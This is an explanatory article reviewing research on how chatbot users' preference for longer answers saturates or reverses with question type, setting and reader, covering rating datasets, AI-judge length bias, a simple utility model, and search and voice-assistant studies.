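# When users stop preferring longer chatbot answers: how the question, the setting and the reader change the preferred length

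## What it means for the preference for longer answers to level off or reverse

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely heavily on ratings to find out which answers users want. People, or other language models, compare two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. The longer answer often wins, but its advantage depends on the request. The advantage can level off once an answer reaches a certain length, and it can reverse for simple requests, where extra words can make people like an answer less. Response length here means the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the answer the user sees, excluding any hidden reasoning before it.

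In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also named Jupiter but added its diameter in miles and kilometres. DeepSeek-V3.2 then described the planet's mass, its composition and the Great Red Spot, and named Jupiter again at the end. The long answers were entirely correct. Borisov and colleagues treat the one word as the minimal sufficient answer, meaning the shortest reply that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. For someone settling a quiz question, the rest is padding, or text that adds length but nothing the user needs.

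A short answer to "Why does the Earth have seasons?" would be "Because the Earth spins on a tilted axis", which is true but explains little to most people. A longer answer can explain that each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year, that sunlight then arrives more steeply and for more hours a day, and that distance is not the cause, since the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. This may take 100 words or more without any padding. Verbosity is length beyond what the request calls for, so a 60-word answer about Jupiter can be verbose when a 100-word answer about the seasons is not.

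The philosopher Paul Grice stated an earlier version of this idea about human conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as is required, and no more informative than that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). Davies (2000) quotes the broader principle behind the maxim, under which speakers fit each contribution to the accepted purpose or direction of the talk. The maxim therefore sets no word count, because the amount of information required varies with the question. It can also conflict with Grice's maxim of quality, which concerns truth, so a speaker sometimes has to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something on too little evidence.

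### How people and models compare answers

Much of the evidence on length comes from side-by-side comparisons, in which a person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and chooses among them or rates them. On the public website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes. The data company Scale AI collects votes during ordinary conversations. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), it occasionally asks users of its chat application to compare the model they have been talking to with a second, hidden model. Users can decline before seeing either answer, and otherwise choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". Both companies turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each chatbot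 a strength β and sets the probability that chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 at σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Equal strengths give a probability of 50%.

Human votes take time and money to collect, so developers also use reward models, which learn from past human or AI judgments to score answers. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer answer is not necessarily more correct. They compared the scores for a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, with the scores for two correct answers, one averaging 171 words and the other stretched by a language model to an average of 477. A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer higher equally often in both comparisons. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better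 than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but usually scored it higher once it was lengthened. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

An AI judge is a language model used to score or compare answers in place of a person. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and, by design, no better. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, so an impartial judge would score zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, meaning that they chose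 the shorter answer slightly more often. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and every judge, including these two, picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Newer models have replaced those five, but AI judges still tend to reward length in at least one field. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on one set of medical questions, each doubling of an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. The comparison did not control for content, so part of the gain may reflect better answers.

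Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text does not make them better. It is hard to measure because good answers are often longer for good reasons. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs in which one output was meant to be better, and in 99.3% of the comparisons that output was also the longer one. Human judges chose it 66.9% of the time, but they could have been responding to its quality or its length. Some of the judges later rated pairs with the lengths reversed. This did not separate length bias from quality either, because shortening a good answer means dropping or compressing something, which may change its substance.

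### A simple model of the preferred length

Saturation is the point beyond which extra length no longer raises users' preference for an answer. Reversal is the range in which extra length lowers it. The preferred length is the answer length a given user likes most for a given request.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found this pattern in real ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Quality scores rose with length, then fell once repetition became a problem, which the researchers took as support for Grice's maxim. The models date from 2023 and current ones probably produce less repetition, so the exact length at which scores peaked matters less now than the fact that they did.

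A small formula helps to explain why there should be a peak and why it should move. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data. Suppose that an answer of L words has the value

U(L) = B(1 − exp(−L/k)) − cL.

B is the most the answer can be worth to the reader. The number k reflects how many words the content needs: the reader has 63% of the possible benefit after k words and 95% after 3k. The last term is the cost of reading, at c per word. One more word adds about (B/k) exp(−L/k) of benefit, an amount that shrinks as the answer grows, and always adds c of cost. The preferred length L* is where the two are equal:

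(B/k) exp(−L*/k) = c, so L* = k ln(B/(ck)).

This holds when B exceeds ck. Otherwise even the first word isn't worth reading, and the reader would be better off with no answer.

In the next example, B = 10 and c = 0.02 for every request, and only k differs. It is 10 for a simple fact and 150 for an explanation.

| Request | Preferred length | Value at 40 words | Value at 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
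| Fact (k = 10) | about 39 words | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Explanation (k = 150) | about 181 words | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixture: 30% facts, 70% explanations | about 127 words | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Adding the same 160 words takes away 3.0 points for the person with the factual question and adds 1.8 points for the person who wanted an explanation. B and c are the same for both people, so the difference comes only from what they asked, not from a general taste for long or short answers.

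Near its peak the explanation's curve is almost flat. Between 150 and 220 words its value changes by less than 0.1, and raters would probably see no difference. By 400 words the value has fallen to 1.3. With the same readers and the same question, researchers who tested only up to 220 words would therefore report saturation, while those who tested up to 400 would report a reversal. If reading took no time, the value would keep rising towards B. An AI judge loses no time by reading, which is one reason it might favour longer answers than a person would.

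The reader's circumstances change c, the penalty for each word. If being in a hurry doubles c, L* falls by k ln 2, from 39 words to 32 for the fact and from 181 to 77 for the explanation. In this model, a change of setting therefore affects the preferred length much more for longer answers than for simple facts.

The model is crude. With these values of B and c, L* never exceeds 184 words for any k, so modeling a request for a long report would also require a larger B. The model also subtracts the same amount for every word, so it leaves out skimming, headings and the chance that a longer answer contains more mistakes.

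### Why an average can hide the reversal

The bottom row of the table pools the two kinds of request. If 30% of requests are factual, 200-word answers are worth about 0.4 more on average than 40-word answers. If every user votes for the answer that is worth more to them, the long answers get 70% of the votes. A developer who saw only these totals would conclude that users want 200-word answers, even though the long answer is much worse for the 30% of requests that are factual.

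The result also depends on the mix of requests. Once factual questions make up more than about 38% of them, the short answers have the higher average, even if no one's preferences change. On Showdown, Scale AI found that coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%, with a high proportion of open questions, small talk and writing requests. A preference for longer answers in the platform's pooled votes reflects that mix, and may not hold for a coding tool or a search box.

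Using one best length for every request does not solve the problem. In the example, the pooled average peaks at about 127 words, which is more than three times the length that suits the fact and well short of the 181 words that suit the explanation. Giving each request the better of the two original lengths raises the average value to 5.1, from 4.2 for always giving the long answer. That gain is more than twice the difference in average value between always giving the long answer and always giving the short one.

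Separating the requests is only part of the remedy, because of how researchers usually measure the effect of length. They estimate a length weight, the change in rating that goes with a given increase in length when other measured features stay the same. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added such a term to the Bradley–Terry model, which then has the form

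P(answer 1 wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γd),

where d measures the difference in length and γ is the weight. They divided the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so that 20 tokens against 40 counts for far more than 500 against 520. Scale AI used the difference in tokens. With either version, a positive γ means that the longer answer always gets a boost, however long both answers already are. A single γ cannot be positive at 50 words and negative at 500.

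Fitting a straight line to a curve with a peak can make length seem irrelevant. In the example, a 100-word explanation is worth 2.87 and a 280-word one is worth 2.85. A line through those two points is almost flat, even though a 181-word explanation is worth 3.39.

When a model uses the logarithm of word count, each extra word has less effect than the one before, but the predicted rating can't rise to a peak and then fall. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used this form on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 100. Ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length. However, the median answer had only 57 words and the models worked under a length cap, so this result is little evidence of what another 300 words would do. To find a peak, researchers need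 to analyze each query type separately, using either a term that lets the effect of length change sign or separate estimates for short, medium and long answers.

The single weight is a rough correction, but it can still help produce the fairer ranking of chatbots that Li and colleagues wanted. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar regression to a benchmark that uses an AI judge. After the correction, the benchmark's results agreed better with Arena's human votes, and developers could no longer raise their scores so easily by making a model wordier. But such a correction removes an average effect of length from the ranking and doesn't show how long any particular answer should be. Li and colleagues also warned that length and quality may rise together, for instance when a model sets out its steps on a reasoning question. In that case, the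 regression counts some of the effect of quality as an effect of length.

### Votes, stated wishes and continued use

A vote compares only the answers the user was shown. Suppose someone asks a factual question and gets a 300-word answer and a 400-word answer, which are worth 4.0 and 2.0 in the model. The user votes for the first, but the vote doesn't show that a 39-word answer would have been worth 9.0. Showdown's "both bad" option can catch some of these cases, although the ranking formula accepts only a win, a loss or a tie.

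Users' stated preferences about length agree only partly with their ratings. Chen and colleagues searched the PRISM participants' written feedback with a set of wording rules and found that 24% had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found. The preference for more detail may also partly reflect how short the answers were. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The weight was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation in how strongly their requests leaned towards brevity. That difference is modest against the average weight of 5.56, so someone can ask for brevity and still rate the longer answer higher.

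Behaviour can differ from both. On Scale AI's platform, users had by far the most exchanges with GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 Chat ranked first in the votes. Habit or the order in which the models became available could explain the heavy use of GPT-4.1, so it is weak evidence about what people like.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) isolates the problem better by studying waiting time. It examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots, where congestion at the model providers slowed some answers. Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win votes, yet each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. When both answers are slow, the user has to wait whichever one wins, so the vote doesn't reflect the delay. Two overlong answers could likewise tire a reader without affecting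 the vote, though this study measured delay and not length.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. The researchers did not assign the lengths, so harder problems may have led to both longer replies and more confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after they accounted for length, which suggests that a reply's content matters too.

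Both studies look at what people do within a conversation, so they don't test whether long answers wear people out over weeks of use. To test that directly, researchers could give randomly chosen users shorter answers for weeks and count how often they come back.

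## What large collections of chatbot ratings show about length

Researchers can study datasets containing hundreds of thousands of human ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers. No experimenter set the length of those answers, so researchers have to account for other differences between them when estimating how ratings change with length. In most of their estimates, ratings rise with length, but the size of the increase depends on the prompt, the reader and how long the answers already were.

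### Several answers to the same prompt

PRISM is especially useful because its participants rated several answers to each prompt. Chen and colleagues' October 2026 reanalysis covers 1,396 participants in 35 countries, who rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Each participant first filled in a survey about what matters in an AI's answers, then held about six conversations. Participants chose the subject of some conversations, and in others they had to discuss their values or a controversial topic. The main analysis uses the ratings of the answers to each conversation's opening prompt.

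The analysis compares only answers within the same conversation, because people use rating scales differently. Someone who gives two answers 90 and 80 and someone who gives them 50 and 40 both show a gap of 10 points. The regression has the form

rating = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + e.

Here a is a constant for the conversation that accounts for the difficulty of the prompt and the generosity of the rater. The x terms are twelve measured features of the text, such as its word count (on a logarithmic scale), its lists and headings, and its similarity to the prompt. The other terms stand for the model that wrote the answer (m), the answer's position on the screen (p) and everything left over (e). The length weight is the b for word count.

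That weight of 5.56 points was the largest of any feature. Similarity to the prompt had a weight of 3.69, lists and headings 1.93, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers −2.14. In a typical conversation the best and worst answers were 52 points apart, so 5.56 points is a modest advantage. The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. The regression therefore did not measure most of what made participants prefer one answer to another.

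Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from a single model, and the length weight was 1.84, about a third of the weight for opening questions. Differences in skill between models can't explain these preferences, so the lower weight may be closer to the effect of length itself. The comparison is imperfect because follow-up questions differ from opening ones.

The weight also depended on the prompt. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. Compared with conversations where participants chose the subject, it was 1.68 points higher in conversations on controversial topics and 0.96 higher in conversations about values. Long prompts and controversial questions may need longer answers, because a long prompt usually contains more to address and a controversial question has several sides. Chen and colleagues found that participants credited longer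 answers with covering more viewpoints, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that models in 2023 often gave short, evasive answers to controversial questions. The regression controlled for common refusal phrases, but a brief evasive answer without them would have counted only as short.

The weight stays positive despite this variation. If it is 5.56 for a prompt of average length, the same trend gives about 4.2 for a prompt one standard deviation shorter and 2.8 for a prompt two standard deviations shorter. The PRISM data therefore suggest that people who ask short questions value longer answers less, but not that they dislike them.

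### Participants who asked for shorter answers

Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. Similarly, 32% praised an answer for its detail and 12% for its brevity. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about a quarter of the detected requests were false alarms. The search also missed most real requests, but it missed both kinds at similar rates, so requests for more detail probably did outnumber requests for less.

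The researchers also scored each participant on the length requests they made in their other conversations, from −1 for someone who always asked for longer answers to +1 for someone who always asked for shorter ones. Each full point on this scale lowered the length weight by 6.16 (with a standard error of about 1.5). Someone at +1 would therefore have a weight of around zero (5.56 − 6.16 = −0.6), which suggests that even these people would stop rewarding length without clearly penalizing it. This is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone was that consistent, and errors in detecting requests may have blurred the true relationship.

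The link held when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations, so it can't come only from people explaining ratings they had already given. Requests had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation. A participant may write "too long" when all four answers are too long, which gives no reason to rate one above another.

Asking people about their priorities was less useful. How participants ranked qualities such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness in the opening survey had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length. Their written requests did help predict their choices, but adding them to a model that already predicted 65.8% of choices correctly improved its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A developer who wants to set answer length for each user would need more than a few comments from that user.

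### Why PRISM may stop short of the reversal

The median answer in PRISM was 57 words, which is short by current standards, and the length cap cut off 12.9% of answers mid-sentence. Participants were therefore mostly choosing between short and very short answers.

Under the formula in the previous section, lengthening the explanation from 30 to 60 words raises its value from 1.2 to 2.1, and going on to 120 words raises it to 3.1, because the preferred length is about 181 words. For the simple fact, the preferred length is about 39 words, so 60 words is already too many, but the value only falls from 8.9 at 30 words to 8.8 at 60, which raters would hardly notice. The loss becomes obvious at 120 words, where the value is 7.6, but PRISM contains few answers of that length.

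The mix of conversations also makes it harder to find a point where users stop preferring longer answers. About 61% were about values or controversial topics, where a one-line answer is rarely enough. PRISM's positive length weight is therefore mainly evidence that people disliked answers that were too thin. Some of the participants returned two years later for *PRISM-X* (2026), which studied models trained on individual users' preferences. Length was again a statistically significant predictor of what they preferred.

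### An early curve with a peak

Hosking and colleagues collected ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers in 2023, and over some range of lengths, longer outputs scored lower. The researchers gathered 900 outputs, some written by four models and the rest taken from the human-written text in each dataset. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked it for ten kinds of error, including repetition, refusal and factual mistakes.

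The drop appears in an appendix figure that plots quality scores and error rates against word count. It coincides with more repetition, so it comes at least partly from a defect of those models. It therefore doesn't show that readers would tire of a long answer without repetition. Product descriptions and instructions also tend to differ in length, so part of the curve may reflect the task rather than length.

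The crowdworkers also agreed much more about some errors than others. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. A refusal is easy to see, but checking a fact takes work. Length is as easy to see as a refusal, so raters may rely on it when they can't easily check the content.

### How Chatbot Arena separates length from model strength

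On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a model that writes long answers might rank highly because it is better or because voters like long answers. The style control that Li and colleagues developed, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes, tries to tell these apart. LMSYS was the research group that ran the site. The full version adds formatting to the length term described earlier. For each vote i, the predicted chance that the left answer wins is

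Pᵢ = σ(β_left − β_right + γ·zᵢ),

where β is again a model's strength, z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and γ holds the weight of each difference. Let yᵢ be 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the values of β and γ that minimize

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)],

which is small when the predicted chances match the votes.

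Suppose two models are compared many times. When their answers are equally long, each wins half the votes. When the first model's answer is one unit longer on the regression's scale, it wins 56%. The regression would rate the models equally strong and give length a weight of about 0.25. An ordinary ranking would put the first model ahead if it usually wrote the longer answer.

In the August 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. Controlling for length alone moved xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Connor Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression and found a length weight of 0.238. Voters' preference for longer answers had hardly changed in eight months, although newer models had joined the site.

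Both analyses give a single length weight for all prompts. LMSYS compared rankings separately for difficult prompts but didn't give a separate length weight for them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better breakdown, based on about 12,600 votes from March to May 2025 in Arena's search tab, where chatbots look things up on the web before they answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts by purpose and estimated a separate length weight for factual lookups, such as a question about who invented something.

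| Votes | Length weight | Chance that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Search Arena, all prompts | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 53.9% |

The last column assumes a difference of one unit on each regression's own length scale, so comparisons between the two sites are only approximate. Within Search Arena, the weight for factual lookups was less than half the overall weight. Miroyan and colleagues take this to mean that users prefer less verbose answers for factual questions than for other questions. That reading is fair, but the weight is still positive, so longer answers did better on average even for factual lookups.

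This fits poorly with the idea that people want simple facts in a sentence or two. The answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, far more than most such facts need. People who open a search tool may want context and sources along with the fact, and they voted more often for answers with more citations, including citations irrelevant to the claim. Longer answers have room for more citations, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for visible sources. Factual lookups made up only 19.3% of prompts, so this result rests on roughly 2,400 votes if people voted on them as often as on other prompts. Preference could also rise with length up to a point and then fall, which a single weight would not show.

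Outside researchers could look for that peak because Arena has made its ranking code public and releases a fraction of its votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### Levelling off among longer answers

Votes on the French site compar:IA allow separate estimates for short and long answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models. The answers were much longer than PRISM's, with a median of 691 tokens and the middle half between 380 and 1,138. These lengths include only the text visible when the user voted, not hidden reasoning or anything the models wrote afterwards.

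An extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, which would take an evenly matched answer from a 50% chance of winning to 52%. When the researchers split the votes by length, the odds rose by 44.6% among the shorter answers (which would take the same 50% chance to 59%) and by 6.3% among the longer ones (to 51.5%).

Some flattening is expected, because 100 extra tokens are a bigger change to a short answer than to a long one. If every doubling of length had the same effect, each extra token would add half as much benefit to an answer twice as long. A typical answer in the longer half was about three times as long as one in the shorter half (1,138 tokens against 380), so the benefit per token would have fallen to about a third. Instead, it fell to about a sixth, from 0.37 to 0.06 in the log odds used in the regression. This comparison assumes that a standard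 deviation is the same number of tokens in both halves. If it is smaller among the short answers, as it probably would be if calculated separately for each half, the benefit per token fell even more steeply.

This is the clearest sign of saturation in any of these collections. It also conflicts with an assumption behind Arena's style control, which treats 600 tokens against 300 the same as 40 against 20. But bad answers may explain some of the contrast. When one answer is very short, the model may have misunderstood the question or given up, in which case the longer answer wins for reasons that have little to do with length.

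The size of the length effect on compar:IA is also uncertain. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, lists and repeated words, so it is hard to separate the effects of these features from the effect of length in the regression. When the analysis included only votes on randomly chosen pairs of models, the estimated length effect fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Bold text had a larger effect than length, at 11.0%, whereas LMSYS found in 2024 that formatting was a minor factor. The two analyses measure length differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

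On compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the control for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting for style makes a ranking a better guide to what models can do. Their own fully adjusted ranking correlated less strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance, than the raw votes did (0.64 versus 0.72). With 38 models compared, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing the effects of length, formatting and vocabulary produced a better measure of ability. Better models may write longer answers partly because they have more to say, so voters who favor longer answers may sometimes be right to do so.

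### Trained annotators and requests with different needs

Site visitors vote quickly and don't have to explain their choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more carefully collected dataset, which NVIDIA built to train reward models. It has 40,476 samples, each with two answers to the same request. Three to five annotators chose the better answer in each pair, rated it from "slightly better" to "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators needed software engineering experience to judge code and a relevant degree to judge science questions.

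The instructions varied with the kind of request. For programming tasks, annotators had to consider whether the code contained enough comments for a reader to follow it, so they were judging whether the answer had enough text for its purpose rather than how long it was. Answers with code were the longest in the dataset, averaging 2,101 characters, compared with 1,734 for general requests. An annotator following these instructions could reasonably reward extra text in a program and object to the same amount after a simple fact. The scores give only an overall preference, but the annotators' written justifications might show how often this happened.

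Wang and colleagues' data cleaning could hide some of the variation between readers. They kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other and dropped any sample where those three differed widely, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something. This removes careless judgments, and the remaining ones agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (another measure of agreement, with a maximum of 1). But if one annotator wants a quick answer and another wants a full explanation, their disagreement is information about preferred length, and the cleaning would tend to discard it. A reward model trained on the remaining data would learn what most annotators liked but little about how much they differed.

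### How close the ratings come to a reversal

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how much the length weight varies from person to person, after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. On this adjusted scale, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and another 0.17 between conversations with the same person.

If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would have a negative length weight on average, and the weight would be negative in about 17% of individual conversations. Some readers would therefore have preferred the shorter answer even among PRISM's brief ones. These percentages depend heavily on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that people hardly differ at all. It is also not possible to identify these readers from the ratings, because estimates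 of each person's length weight from two random halves of their conversations had a correlation of only 0.02.

In these ratings, the length weight is higher for long prompts, lower for factual lookups and much lower when the answers are already long. These differences don't amount to a reversal, which would require a weight below zero for some recognizable kind of request. A reversal is most likely among long answers to simple questions, but none of these analyses isolates that case. Search Arena looks at factual questions separately but doesn't split them by answer length, and compar:IA groups answers by length without distinguishing between kinds of question.

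## How the preferred length changes with the question and the setting

The large rating collections don't settle whether people ever prefer shorter answers on average, because nobody controlled the length of those answers. Other researchers have varied length themselves, for instance by cutting one passage to several sizes. In their experiments, people prefer shorter answers when a search needs only a phrase or a sentence. They also prefer a voice assistant to give a simple fact on its own rather than in a full sentence. For several everyday voice requests, people are almost evenly divided between shorter and longer answers, and for broad topics, many want longer ones. The clearest preferences for shorter answers come from studies of search results and voice assistants, so they may not fully apply to today's chatbots.

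### Questions that need a phrase and questions that need an article

Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe (2008), in *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths*, tested whether the best answer length depends on the type of query. Three paid crowdworkers read each of 12,790 web queries and said what kind of answer it called for and how long the best answer would be. The workers usually chose short answers for queries about numbers and longer ones for queries seeking advice or general information.

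For the second stage, the researchers kept only queries on which all three workers agreed about both the type and the length. They ended up with 146 queries that Wikipedia could answer. For each query, workers found one correct passage and cut it to five sizes: a phrase, a sentence, a paragraph, a section and the whole article. For "Who was the first person to scale K2?", the phrase was the names of the two climbers. The paragraph added the expedition's leader, an earlier failed attempt and the man who carried up the oxygen. Eight to ten judges then rated each version from 0 to 10.

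| Best length, according to the first group | Change in rating for each step up in size | Implied change from phrase to article |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | −0.85 | −3.4 |
| Sentence | −0.55 | −2.2 |
| Paragraph | +0.33 | +1.3 |
| Article | +0.86 | +3.4 |

The first two rows show a reversal. Every version was correct, so the judges weren't marking the longer ones down for mistakes. The last column multiplies each slope by four steps. This is only a rough guide, because a straight line can't show a peak in the middle. Judges hardly minded a result one size away from the ideal but strongly disliked one several sizes away. The benefit-and-cost model described earlier has a similar shape, with a nearly flat top and a clear loss further out.

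The experiment probably makes the reversal look stronger than it would be in a chatbot. The researchers told judges that they were especially interested in length, which invited the judges to penalize it. The extra text was also whatever surrounded the answer in Wikipedia, whereas a chatbot writes its extra text for the question.

The queries were also unusually clear, since only 1,099 of the original 12,790 (about 9%) got full agreement on both type and length. For a quarter of the queries, no two workers agreed on the best length. A short search query often doesn't show how much the person wants to read, and a chatbot that sees only the prompt has the same problem.

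Cutrell and Guan (2007), in *What are you looking for?*, measured performance instead of opinion. They tracked people's eyes as they used search results with snippets (the text under each link) of different lengths. Some tasks were informational, such as finding out when the Titanic sailed and from which port. Others were navigational, meaning the person wanted a particular website. According to Kaisser and colleagues, who summarize the study, 22 participants did six tasks of each kind. Snippets of six or seven lines made them 24 seconds faster on average at finding information than shorter snippets did, but 10 seconds slower at finding a website. The eye tracking suggested that the extra text drew attention away from the web address, which they needed to identify the site. This isn't a direct test of answer length, since a snippet only helps someone choose a link, but it shows that extra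 text can slow people down even when it is accurate and easy to ignore.

Two other search studies that Kaisser and colleagues review found no reversal. In 2007, Rose and colleagues compared snippets of two, three and four lines and found no effect of length, though that range may have been too narrow. In 2003, Lin and colleagues showed 32 computer science students correct answers in four forms: alone, in a sentence, in a paragraph and in a full document. Of these students, 53% preferred the paragraph, 23% preferred the document, 20% preferred the sentence, and only one student preferred the answer alone.

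Lin's result seems to conflict with the falling ratings for phrase queries. One reason may be that Lin's students named a single favorite form after eight question scenarios, while Kaisser's judges rated each query separately. A paragraph could be the best choice overall even if it was too long for some of the questions. The students may also have wanted enough context to trust the answer or to learn something related. Either way, people who ask a question with a short, exact answer don't always want only that answer.

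In the Search Arena votes, which involve newer chatbots, longer answers still had an advantage for factual lookups, though a smaller one. But the models were already adjusting the length of their answers to the request. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers averaged 168 words for factual lookups, 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing. The estimated effect of length on votes for factual lookups therefore shows whether voters wanted longer or shorter answers than the models typically gave to such requests.

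At about six characters per word, Kaisser's paragraphs averaged roughly 80 words and the sections roughly 260. A 168-word answer falls between them, in a range where the 2008 judges gave lower ratings to answers for phrase queries. Unlike those judges, the Search Arena voters asked their own questions, weren't told to think about length, and could see citations. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. To find out, researchers could have people ask their own factual questions and randomly show each person a 20-, 80- or 170-word version of the same chatbot answer.

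*AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) reports a much stronger preference for brevity in AI search. It found that 47% of participants preferred a product whose sample answer had 113 words, while 4% preferred ChatGPT, whose answer had 466. This result deserves little weight because Esposito founded the company that makes the winning product, the figure of 10,000 participants is an estimate, and the products differed in sources and style as well as length. The ranking also doesn't follow length closely, since Brave's assistant came second with 237 words, ahead of Claude with 195.

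### Answers that people hear

People listening to a long answer can't skip to the useful part as readers can, so each extra word takes more of their time. The preferred length should therefore be shorter for spoken answers.

Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022), in *Keep it Short*, built a voice assistant that handled eight common requests in three styles. When asked how many people live in the United States, it could reply with a full sentence, with "US population: 328 million" or with "328 million". For a command such as setting a timer, the shortest style was "Okay", or no words if the user could see or hear the result. The full sentences took a median of 4.03 seconds to speak, the keyword replies 2.38 seconds and the shortest replies 1.13 seconds. The researchers recruited 72 voice assistant users and excluded one for inconsistent answers. Each participant tried every request in every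 style, then picked a favorite for each request.

| Request | Full sentence | Keywords | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Calendar | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| News | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| General knowledge | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Timer | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Music | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Reminder | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Change a color on the screen | 21% | 35% | 44% |

Keywords were the most popular choice for five of the eight requests, but there was no overall winner. On average, keywords got 41% of the choices, full sentences 35% and the shortest replies 25%. For weather, timers and reminders, the gap between keywords and full sentences was about one person, so those results show indifference.

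The preference for longer answers reversed more clearly on the general knowledge question. More than twice as many people chose the keyword reply as the full sentence, which contained the same information plus linking words. For news, more people preferred full sentences, which Haas and colleagues suggest may be because people are used to hearing newsreaders speak that way.

For the general knowledge question, the participants' usefulness ratings did not differ detectably between styles, but they rated the shortest reply as more efficient than the full sentence. People can therefore find a long and a short reply equally useful and still prefer the short one, and a survey that measured only usefulness would not detect that preference.

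These replies lasted only a few seconds, far less than a chatbot's explanation would take to read aloud. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) tested longer answers, using 80 prompts that someone might say to a voice assistant, such as how to start running or why camels can survive for long without water. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and people either read them or heard them in a synthetic voice. Three people judged each spoken answer.

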